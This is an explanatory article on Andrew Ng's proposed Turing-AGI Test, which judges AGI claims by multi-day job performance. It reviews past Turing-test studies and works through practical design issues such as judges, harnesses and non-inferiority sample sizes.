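# Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test: judging claims of artificial general intelligence by real job performance

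## What Andrew Ng proposed and why

In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test to determine whether an AI system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do whatever a human mind can do. The system gets a computer with internet access, trains for a job and does it over several days. It passes if it works as well as a skilled person. Ng also wanted to reduce hype in the industry. He thinks companies have been announcing that AGI is close by lowering the standard for what counts as AGI.

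Ng was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, and co-founded the online course company Coursera. His business interests are in AI education and investment. He founded the course provider DeepLearning.AI and, as Fortune (2018) reported, the startup incubator AI Fund. In 2026 he started a tutoring company with $100 million from Coursera, according to LearnVector's *A new AI company from Andrew Ng*.

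### AGI, benchmarks and the imitation game

AGI has no universally accepted definition, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Ng defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, and he has kept to this definition for years with small changes of wording. In an earlier letter, in The Batch's *Demand For AI Skills Exceeds Supply, Robot Dogs Learn to Fetch*, he described a system that can learn to perform any mental task that a typical human can. In a 2024 interview that Business Insider reported, his examples were driving a car, flying a plane and writing a PhD thesis. The word "learn" matters because when Ng talks about driving, he usually adds how little practice a person needs. A machine that picks up each new skill only after a long engineering effort would therefore fall short of his definition, even if it ended up with many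 skills.

Researchers mostly compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Nearly all benchmarks use a fixed test set, meaning that the tasks are chosen before testing begins and are the same for every system. Many older benchmarks consist of questions and answers. Newer ones often test agents, which are AI systems that take many steps with software tools (a browser, a spreadsheet, a code editor) to reach a goal. Only an agent could take Ng's test, because a model that can only reply to messages cannot do a job.

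The first half of the test's name comes from Alan Turing. In a 1950 paper, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge cannot reliably do so. The judge may ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess problem. Ng's test also lets the judge choose what to ask of the machine, but the machine does not have to pass as human.

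### The rules

Ng published the proposal on 2 January 2026 in *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), issue 334 of DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter, The Batch, and posted it on X on 6 January. His letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), states the rules in only a few sentences.

The test subject is either an AI or a skilled professional. Both get a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs what Ng calls a multi-day "experience", a work trial that takes place entirely through that computer. Neither the AI nor the person learns in advance what the work will be. Ng compares the setup to remote work on a fully working computer without a webcam, so the test excludes anything that needs hands, a vehicle or a face on camera.

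Ng's one worked example is a call center. The subject first trains for the operator's job, then takes calls. It receives feedback throughout, as a new employee would from a supervisor, so the judge can see whether it improves when told what it is doing wrong. A computer passes if it "can carry out the work task as well as a skilled human."

The AI does not have to hide what it is. An operator that introduced itself as a machine at the start of every call could still pass if it handled the calls as well as the professional did. Ng made the change because developers mainly want systems that do economically useful work, and fooling people is a different skill. In the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran Turing's game with real judges, fooling them depended partly on faking typing errors.

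Ng does not say how many days a trial should last, who should judge, how many professionals should do the same work for comparison, or how close to their level counts as "as well". He also doesn't say how many jobs an AI must do. The pass condition refers to "the work task", singular, so read literally, one success at one job would be enough. But Ng also argues that the test is a good measure of generality because the judge is free to design any trial, which makes sense only if the AI has to cope with whatever a judge might pick. This broader reading fits the rest of the letter much better.

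On 20 January 2026, less than three weeks after the letter appeared, Ng sat on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Digital Watch's report of the session, *Corporate Ladders, AI Reshuffled* (2026), he argued that AI can handle 30 to 40% of most jobs and that people are still essential for the rest. The report also lists call center operator among the few roles he thought faced complete displacement. Ng therefore illustrated his AGI test with a job he expects AI to take over entirely, even though he thinks AGI is decades away. If a judge set only call center work, an AI could pass long before it met Ng's definition of AGI, so the test has to draw on jobs where the other 60 to 70% of the work is hard for AI.

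### The argument for a new test

Ng's case runs roughly as follows.

1. The public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work.
2. Businesses that say they might reach AGI within a few quarters usually justify this by setting a much lower bar.
3. Listeners apply the public meaning to the company's claim and conclude that AI is becoming more powerful than it is. High-school students avoid fields they think AGI will soon make pointless, and chief executives choose projects on the assumption that AI will be more capable in a year or two than it is likely to be.
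4. Hype of this kind can inflate an investment bubble. In earlier decades, disappointed expectations brought on "AI winters", when interest and funding fell away, and it could happen again.
5. A public test pegged to the popular meaning of AGI would correct expectations. If every system failed, the hype would subside. If one passed, its makers would have earned the claim and built something very valuable.

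Therefore, Ng concludes, the field needs such a test.

The first three steps rely mostly on Ng's own impressions. He writes that members of the public "likely" believe a real AGI would pass, and that he is seeing students and executives misled, but he cites no survey for either claim. The second step is easier to check against the record. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president Greg Brockman gave a definition or a test when they spoke in September 2026 as if AGI had arrived.

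Ng also stands to benefit if hype about AGI subsides. He says he wants investment in AI to continue, and that less hype would be a more reliable way to sustain it. He also sells courses, so he loses business if students decide that learning is pointless. His argument may still be right, but his interest in it is a reason to want better evidence about students and executives than his impressions of them.

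The fifth step has a logical gap, but only when a system passes. Ng reasons that if computers are as intelligent as people, then surely they can do work tasks as well as a person one might hire. If so, a system that cannot do the work is not AGI, even if its makers call it that. But a system that can do the judge's work is not necessarily AGI in Ng's sense, because a system less intelligent than people might also be able to do it.

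Ng's favorite examples of AGI go beyond what his test can measure. In an interview with India's Economic Times at Davos, which Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarizes, he said AGI should be able to spend five years writing a PhD thesis, or learn in minutes to drive a truck through a jungle. A trial of several days is far too short for the thesis, and a remote worker's computer is no help with the truck. The mismatch comes from the two standards in Ng's letter. The test fits "most or all knowledge work", which Ng thinks is what the public means by AGI, reasonably well, but his own definition, "any intellectual task that a human can", is broader. The weaker standard is enough for refuting premature claims. Ng says he would also welcome letting a company "claim the mantle of achieving AGI", but that requires the stronger standard unless everyone agrees to accept the public's.

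### The complaint about published test sets

Ng's second reason for wanting a judge would hold even if no company had ever exaggerated. When a benchmark's test set is fixed in advance, he argues, AI teams end up "at least indirectly" tuning their models to it. He gives three well-known examples: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (problems from an American high-school mathematics competition) and SWE-bench (bugs to fix in real software projects).

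This can happen indirectly, without anyone cheating. A team might train several versions of a model, keep whichever scores best on SWE-bench, collect more training data of the kind that seemed to help, and repeat the process for a year. The model would never see the answers, but it would become specialized in the sort of bug that SWE-bench contains, and its score would rise faster than its general ability to fix bugs. Ng adds that a fixed test set covers only a narrow part of intelligence, so even an uninflated score is weak evidence of generality.

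A judge who invents the work and keeps it secret addresses the first problem fairly directly, since a team cannot tune for a trial it has never seen. How much a judge helps with the second depends on how varied the trials are. In a post titled *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a contributor to DeepLearning.AI's community forum liked the idea of a judge-led test but doubted that any human-designed test could be novel enough to avoid known patterns. That standard seems too strict, since professionals starting a new job also rely constantly on known patterns. Ng's comparison requires only that the AI's makers have not prepared for the particular trial, though if the same judges set similar trials every year, teams would start to learn their habits.

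### What Ng has said about AGI before and since

Ng was once more optimistic about the timing. TIME recounts that in 2010 he pitched Google's leaders on training neural networks on vast amounts of data and suggested that this could lead to AGI. He recalled being "quite bullish about AGI" at the time. By the 2024 interview he thought it was decades off. In late 2025 he told NBC News that training AI was still so complex and manual that today's methods would not get all the way to AGI by themselves, according to *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

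Ng took the same position in interviews in early 2026. Stellar Moments reports that he told the Economic Times that reaching AGI would take breakthroughs nobody can yet identify. He thought automating and redesigning workflows would keep everyone busy for a decade without AGI, and did not mean his remark as a gloomy forecast for AI as a business. He was more specific about timing in a 27 February interview, which Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) introduces. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the field is closer than it used to be, but that AI on a par with human intelligence is still "many decades away".

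That puts him on the late side even among researchers. PYMNTS also mentions an October 2025 study in which AI experts estimated when AI that does all tasks better and more cheaply than humans would be feasible. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The study's threshold differs from Ng's and is in some ways higher, since it requires AI to beat people on cost as well as quality. Even so, the 50% date is about two decades away, while Ng expects AGI to take "many" decades.

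Ng still held this view in August. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that people have a massive store of context that AI lacks, built up from decades of conversation and from knowing their own businesses. He saw no plausible path for AI to close the gap "for many decades". This argument applies better to employment than to his own test, because the judge in a work trial gives both subjects an unfamiliar job and trains them for it, so the professional arrives without inside knowledge of that workplace. General experience of people and of the trade would still help, but the advantage should be smaller than a long-serving employee's.

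In a video interview later that month, Ng attributed his disagreement with Huang to different definitions of AGI. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he said that with a low enough bar, one could claim AGI arrived decades ago, and that he expects it to take decades to work through the list of things AI still cannot do. He also said that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) reports him adding that the companies had renegotiated the deal and the incentive was gone.

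Ng accuses the industry of exaggerating AI's dangers as well as its progress, and had already done so at a US Senate forum in December 2023. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that talk of human extinction from AI was "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry stokes such fears for publicity and to shape regulation. The Next Web, which published the article, had looked into that month's wave of warnings and found people imitating one another rather than a coordinated campaign. Both here and in the January letter, the complaint is that companies overstate what AI can do because they benefit from it.

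Ng has kept his definition of AGI fixed throughout, and he thinks the companies he criticizes have not. His forecast is hard to disprove, because "many decades" is a long time and he says the breakthroughs he is waiting for are unknown. The Turing-AGI Test could provide some evidence against it sooner. An AI that passed repeated trials in varied jobs within the next few years, even without ever writing a thesis, would make his timeline look badly wrong.

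As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported running the test, and there is no sign of a competition in preparation. In his letter, Ng mentions a competition only as a possibility ("If we run a Turing-AGI Test competition") and names no organizer, date or prize.

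## What live Turing tests show about tests run by judges

People have run Turing's test since 1991, sometimes for prize money. The results support Ng's decision to drop deception. They give less reason for confidence in the part he kept, a judge who can ask for anything, because judges have often been unskilled, rushed or told not to ask the most revealing questions.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, established the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), a Harvard computer scientist who had served as one of the referees, wrote its fullest critique, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

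The prize committee thought no program of the time could win Turing's unrestricted game, so it added two rules. Each conversation had to stay on a single topic chosen by the program's author, and judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile." The committee recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computer science through a newspaper job advertisement. Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human, then marked where they thought the ranking divided machines from people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

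Six programs and four people were supposed to take part, but equipment trouble reduced the number of people to two, and press deadlines shortened each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judges thought the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, was human. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human would know that much about it.

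Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation," which is a style rather than a subject. His program often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped, a technique from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, and nonsensical results passed for whimsy. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse," after an earlier program that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists reading transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, who also change the subject and ignore questions.

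After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, or ask the same question several times. The rules forbade both as trickery.

Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome and that the technology was not ready for it. The complaint about design matters most for Ng's test. Turing's game is demanding because the judge can probe wherever the machine seems weak. The committee removed that freedom, and the entrant who best exploited the restricted format won.

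Later organizers lifted the topic restriction and eventually gave judges 25 minutes with each pair, but entrants kept inventing characters. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, which expressed strong views on Bill Clinton and narrowly beat a program that posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. No program ever won the larger prizes reserved for one that judges could not tell from a person. The last contest had no human competitors, and visitors knew they were talking to machines. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the prize for the fifth time, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019).

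Ng writes in his letter that fooling Loebner judges depended partly on simulating typing errors. The 1991 transcripts fit this claim. Weintraub's program typed "therfore" and put a stray bracket in the middle of "prefer," though the day's faulty equipment may have produced some of the odd characters. Organizers of later contests controlled typing speed so that programs would not give themselves away by being too fast. But Shieber attributes the 1991 win mainly to the choice of topic, and he does not estimate how many votes the errors were worth. The Loebner evidence therefore supports Ng's claim that typing errors played a part, but not much more. The evidence from recent experiments is stronger.

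### GPT-4.5 and the five-minute game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at UC San Diego, have run the best-known modern tests. In their early experiments, a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was a person. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, and took actual humans for human in only 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) got 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. GPT-4 seems to have passed if the standard is a coin toss, but judges took it for human much less often than they did the people who took part.

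Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, moved to the three-party game that Turing described. Each judge chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes, and then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would therefore be right half the time, and a judge who chose the AI also took a real person for the machine. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers randomly assigned these 284 people to be judges or human partners, so only some of them were judges.

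Some of the models received only a short instruction saying they were in a Turing test. Others received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people* adds that this prompt also told them to make typos, skip punctuation and be bad at math.

The final paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It included a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The table shows how often judges picked each system as the human.

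| System | Prompt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% | – |

The drop from 73% to 59% is weak evidence that extra time helps judges, because the replication used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. LLaMa, the better comparison, scored 56% both times, so tripling the conversation length does not seem to have helped judges identify it as a machine.

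This may be because most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to guess "human" when a partner made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something or answered informally. So typing errors did help a partner seem human, but they are hard to fake well. Jones told Popular Science, in *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, that a model told to misspell will misspell every word, which is unconvincing.

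These findings support Ng's decision to drop deception from his test. GPT-4.5 won the game using a prompt with instructions to be bad at math, which no employer would want from a new hire. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says the game is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness."

### Short tests and untrained judges

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the details were less convincing than the headline. Marcus argues that fooling some people for a few minutes does not show that a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. He also thinks the Turing test measures human gullibility, and that passing it would prove little even under stricter conditions.

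Marcus's main example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and persuaded a third of the judges at a 2014 contest that it was human. Its author called the result a milestone. Marcus says it contributed nothing of lasting value to AI, and he sees the introverted, slang-using persona from the 2025 test as the same sort of trick. He overstates his case when he says that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o did lose, by two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 beat ELIZA comfortably.

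Jones and Bergen can cite Turing to defend both their time limit and their choice of judges. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. A machine meets that forecast if it fools judges at least 30% of the time, which GPT-4.5 did even without its persona. But Goostman also met it, so following Turing's forecast is a weak defense of the test. Jones told Popular Science that Turing was not laying out a methodology, and that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, a point on which he and Marcus largely agree.

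The fifteen-minute replication partly answers the complaint about time, but not the one about judges, who again came from Prolific. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. This is only a correlation, but it gives some support to Marcus's complaint about the judges.

One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Large language models pass the Turing test*, tried the researchers' public version of the test and identified the human with two questions. They asked how many words were in the sentence they were typing. The AI said eight, and stuck to that answer when challenged. The human correctly said nine, and sounded puzzled by the follow-up. A question with a checkable answer was more useful for telling the two apart in a minute than small talk usually was in fifteen. However, this was a single game against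 an unidentified model, and the next model may count correctly.

### Judges who ask and judges who only read

A much larger study compared judges who could question the AI with judges who could not. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The material came from 636 people and 37 AI systems doing six tasks, such as captioning images, holding conversations and naming objects in pictures.

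In most of these tests, the judge saw a finished answer or conversation and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The team's 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, defines a detectability score as the average of the share of human answers that judges labeled human and the share of machine answers they labeled machine. A score of 0.5 means the judges could not tell humans from machines, and 1.0 means they were always right. Conversation and image captioning both scored 0.57, and word association scored 0.53. Many of the systems were old, including GPT-3 and the chatbot Blenderbot, so confusing judges who could only read did not require better models.

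Judges' education made no significant difference to their accuracy. Practice with feedback improved it slightly, but the gain could have been chance. Longer conversations helped only a little. A group of 33 AI experts recognized machine answers more often than other judges did, but they were no better at recognizing human ones.

The researchers then built a live version in which the judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app. Judges told them apart every time, even when the human players tried to pass as machines. The AI's refusals ("I am an artificial intelligence program") and the length and timing of its replies also helped reveal it, so the questioning doesn't account for all of the judges' accuracy. When the team repeated the live test using a LLaMa model with its safeguards disabled, the 28 judges made some mistakes, though they improved as conversations went on.

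Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) better isolated the effect of questioning by giving transcripts of Turing tests to new judges, who did worse than the original interrogators and worse than chance overall. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did poorly as judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones argue that a Turing test also evaluates the judge, since the result is only as good as the judge's ability to tell humans from machines.

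Replacing human judges with AI does not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that beat human judges on captions and word associations, but in conversation the classifiers did slightly worse than people on AI systems that were not in their training data. General chatbots can do far worse. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots, acting as judges, identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

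Zhang and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how well a system imitated people and how it scored on conventional measures. In captioning, for instance, some systems were about equally hard to tell from people, but their captions differed in accuracy. A judge who rewards human-like answers may therefore learn very little about a system's competence.

### When the judge and the target are both machines

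Imitation can track ability under other conditions. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) replace the human with any system that can exchange messages. To compare systems A and B, they have a copy of B judge an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B. A passes if the judge's chance of identifying the partner correctly is at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance above guessing. Roughly, if A can imitate B convincingly, A counts as at least as capable as B.

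An obvious flaw in the definition is that A will fail, however capable it is, if every copy of B knows a secret password and asks for it. The researchers therefore define a variant in which A can talk to a copy of B beforehand and so learn the password. In another variant, the judge is a third system.

The researchers tried the game on nine language models. The models' scores fell into tiers that broadly matched standard benchmarks, although the game has no fixed test set. Judges looked for stylistic habits, but they also asked science and logic questions more often than human judges do in ordinary Turing tests. The ranking stayed fairly stable when the researchers banned questions about identity and surface style and told the judges to probe for substance.

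This is encouraging for the part of Turing's design that Ng keeps, because it shows that a judge who invents the questions during the test can produce a sensible ranking of ability, at least among nine models from the same period. It probably helped that these judges asked about logic, while the San Diego judges asked about people's day. But the two studies also differed in whom the machines were imitating, so the questions can't be the whole explanation.

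### Longer games with expert judges

Well before GPT-4.5, people with money or forecasts at stake had written stricter rules. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and get a median rank for humanness at least as good as that of two of the three people. Under these rules, a program could not pass just because it did well for a few minutes or one of its human opponents seemed unusually robotic.

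A question on the forecasting site Metaculus sets out a "long, informed, adversarial" test. Long means at least two consecutive hours. Informed means that the judges and the human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. Adversarial means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the humans do their best to prove they are human. Despite these strict conditions, the pass mark is lenient. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the people, so with five people, half the judges need to rate it above only one of them.

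Each condition fixes a fault in the earlier contests. Loebner's judges had seven minutes, no expertise and a ban on trickery, while these judges have hours, know where AI systems fail and are told to look there. The machine still has to pass as human, though, so an AI that did everything well but said it was an AI would fail both tests.

### What carries over to a work test

Ng's judge has to decide whether the work is good, not guess who is the machine, so slang and typos no longer matter. But polished work can hide mistakes, much as whimsy hid the limits of Weintraub's program. None of these experiments measured how well people assess work, so their lessons apply only by analogy. They suggest using a judge who knows the trade and how AI tends to fail, and who intervenes during the trial, by changing an instruction or asking for a decision to be explained, rather than just grading the files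 at the end.

Ng's test lasts several days, far longer than even Kapor and Kurzweil's interviews, but the extra length alone may not make it much more rigorous. LLaMa did as well in fifteen minutes of mostly small talk as in five. A three-day trial that repeated the same easy phone call would have a similar weakness. The extra days are valuable if the judge uses them to make the work harder or to check whether the AI still remembers Monday's correction on Wednesday.

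Weintraub found a loophole when the prize was $1,500. A company with an AGI claim at stake would search much harder for one, and if it had any say in the choice of job, it would benefit from picking one where failures are hard to see. The human professionals also need a reason to work hard. Someone paid a flat fee for a short job may make less effort, which would make it easier for the AI to do the job "as well" as they do.

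Those professionals' performance also has to set the pass mark, because people are far from perfect at the tasks in these tests, including being recognized as people. The number of professionals matters too. In 1991, one human ranked as the most human contestant, but three of the ten judges took the other human, Clay, for a computer. If the equipment failures had left Clay as the only human contestant, the programs would have looked considerably better than they were.

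## What the Turing-AGI Test would need before anyone could run it

Two organizers could follow Ng's rules and reach opposite verdicts on the same AI. One might compare it with a single professional at one easy job, and the other with dozens of professionals at jobs chosen at random. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng sketches an idea and leaves nearly all such decisions to whoever runs the test. Medical researchers and AI testers already know how to handle most of them, but some of their solutions are expensive, and a few are harder to use because Ng gives the judge so much freedom.

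### The judge

Ng has the judge design the trial, but Ng doesn't say who gives feedback during it or who decides at the end whether the AI did as well as the person. If the judge does all three, a judge who is sure that AGI is decades away, or who owns shares in an AI company, could bias the result at each stage without noticing. It would be safer to have one person design the work, another supervise it and a third assess it.

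Ng also doesn't say whether the judge should know which subject is the AI. The assessor can work blind fairly easily when the product is a report or a spreadsheet. Phone calls are harder, because voice and response time can reveal the AI, but assessors could read transcripts with names and timings removed. The supervisor is unlikely to stay blind over several days of conversation, and asking the AI to disguise itself would bring back the deception Ng wanted to remove. Blinding only the assessor seems like a reasonable compromise. AI graders could also assess the work, but they are too unreliable to make the final judgment.

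Some outcomes need no assessor, such as whether the customer had to call again. Customer ratings are less neutral, since some people dislike talking to a machine however well it does the job. Organizers could tell every caller in advance that the operator may be a person or an AI. This would be honest and would at least give the human and the AI the same starting point.

Giving both subjects equal feedback is difficult. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support workers who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. Managers met each worker once a week and might share the fix for a new bug or suggest a better way to calm a frustrated customer. Useful feedback depends on what the worker got wrong, so reading the same script to both subjects would not help either much. A better rule is to correct the same mistake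 in the same way, after the same delay, and to give each subject the same total amount of the supervisor's time.

### The people

"A skilled professional human" could mean someone skilled at the job being tested, or a capable person who is new to it. Ng's call center example starts with a period of training, which suggests a newcomer. The choice matters because people take far longer than a few days to get good at this work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with an AI assistant performed as well after two months as workers without one did after more than six months. An AI might match a person with three days' training and still perform much worse than an experienced worker. If the claim is that AI equals skilled humans, the professionals should be experienced operators who are new only to the products and policies in the trial.

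The people compared with the AI should also get the same manuals and the same number of days to prepare. This will favor the AI, which can read a 500-page manual in minutes, but an employer would benefit from that speed too.

The professional's computer has internet access, so the professional can use a chatbot unless the organizers forbid it. At one software company, an AI assistant increased the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average, so a ban would leave the professionals below the level of many workplaces today. Without a ban, the AI would have to match a person using AI, perhaps a copy of itself. A ban fits Ng's purpose better because he wants to know whether computers are as capable as people, but someone deciding whether to replace staff would want chatbots allowed.

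Which professionals the organizers recruit can also shift the result. Before any of them had the assistant, the workers who would later receive it resolved 2.0 chats an hour, while those who never received it resolved 1.7. Recruiting from the first group would set the bar about 18% higher than recruiting from the second, for the same job at the same company. How the organizers pay the professionals matters too, because a flat fee would remove the incentive of performance bonuses, which managers estimated made up 20 to 40% of a typical worker's pay.

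AI researchers have often been careless about such details. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examines claims that AI had beaten people at understanding language, recommends stating how many people took part and how they were trained, and publishing each person's results so that readers can see the gap between the best and the worst. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's abilities in chemistry and biology, also calls for developers to disclose the uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human's test and the AI's.

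Such differences can make an able subject look incompetent. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recounts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a subject does in a given test, and competence, what it is capable of. An AI that can't get its audio to work in Zoom may still be able to deal with an angry customer. Ng's setup counts the Zoom problem as a failure. That seems fair for remote work, where a person with the same problem would also be useless until someone fixed it, but a report of the trial should separate technical failures like this one from failures of competence.

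### What counts as one AI

A language model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, to do a job. The choice of harness can decide the result. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported an OpenAI model's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In the standard harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it saved, its best score was 62.7%. In a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9% at lower cost.

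Memory should matter at least as much over several days of work. People remember their training without any special arrangement, so denying the AI a memory would be a strange handicap. The simplest rule is to let the developer supply any harness it likes, as long as it hands over the complete system before the trial and changes nothing afterwards. The AI will usually run on the developer's servers, so the developer can see what the secret job is as soon as work begins. Without the ban on changes, its engineers could prepare the system overnight for the second day.

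Freezing the system also makes clear which system produced the result. AGI Society raised this issue about GPT-6 Astra in September. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra formalized and verified it. A company could use its best coding model in one work trial and its best voice model in another, then claim general intelligence for the pair. It seems fair to count them as one AI if a single product selects between the models automatically, but if the company's staff choose, they are doing part of the work.

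Copies raise a similar problem. A hundred copies of an AI could finish a week of calls in about an hour, and a correction given to one could reach all of them, while a human supervisor has to correct each operator. Limiting the AI to one conversation at a time would be artificial, since the support workers in Brynjolfsson's study often handled several chats at once. Copies matter little if the test measures the share of problems solved, but much more if it measures speed.

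Ng mentions neither speed nor cost, and both can conflict with quality. In *Routing to Manage Resolution and Waiting Time in Call Centers*, Mehrotra, Ross and colleagues (2012) used a financial firm's records to simulate ways of assigning calls to operators. The method that resolved the most calls, 90.6%, kept customers waiting more than seven minutes on average. The method with the shortest waits, under four seconds, resolved 86.6%. An AI that could run unlimited copies could always answer immediately, so a single score that combined speed with quality might let it pass while solving fewer problems than a human would.

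Cost is even easier to manipulate. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent by counting only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity. Organizers would do best to decide who passes on quality alone, with a generous time limit, and publish speed and cost alongside the result.

### How many calls it takes

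Suppose the job is call center operator and the measure is the share of calls resolved. The organizers can't prove that the AI and the professionals are exactly equal, because any finite number of calls leaves some uncertainty. Medical researchers face the same problem in showing that a new drug works as well as an old one. They choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "as well", and test whether the new drug's shortfall is smaller than the margin.

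Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed on each side:

n = f × [h(100 − h) + a(100 − a)] / (h − a − d)²

Here h is the percentage of calls that people resolve, a is the AI's true percentage and d is the margin. The factor f depends on how much risk of error the organizers accept. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance of passing an AI that is worse than people by the full margin d, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so f = (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 6.18.

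If people resolve 85% of calls, the AI is equally good and the margin is 5 points, then

n = 6.18 × (85 × 15 + 85 × 15) / 5² = 6.18 × 102 ≈ 631

With a 5-point margin, each side therefore needs about 630 calls. A 10-point margin would need only 158 calls a side, and a 2-point margin would need more than 3,900. The number also depends on how good the AI really is. An AI that resolves 83% of calls is within the 5-point margin, but the test would need about 1,850 calls a side to give it the same 80% chance of passing.

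A company would prefer a wide margin, so the organizers have to set it before they see any results. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes this as a requirement in medicine, where researchers should also justify the margin by clinical relevance or earlier evidence. In the trials reviewed in *Non-Inferiority Trials*, nearly all the researchers stated a margin, but only half explained its size. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug because it is safer or cheaper. An employer may likewise accept a slightly worse AI because it is cheaper, but its price is irrelevant to whether it is as capable as a person.

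Failing this kind of test doesn't prove that the AI is worse than people, because the trial may have been too small. To refute a claim of AGI, the organizers would have to show that the AI's shortfall is larger than the margin, which takes fairly few calls when the AI is bad at the job. If the AI really resolves only 70% of calls, a trial with about 210 calls a side would have an 80% chance of showing that.

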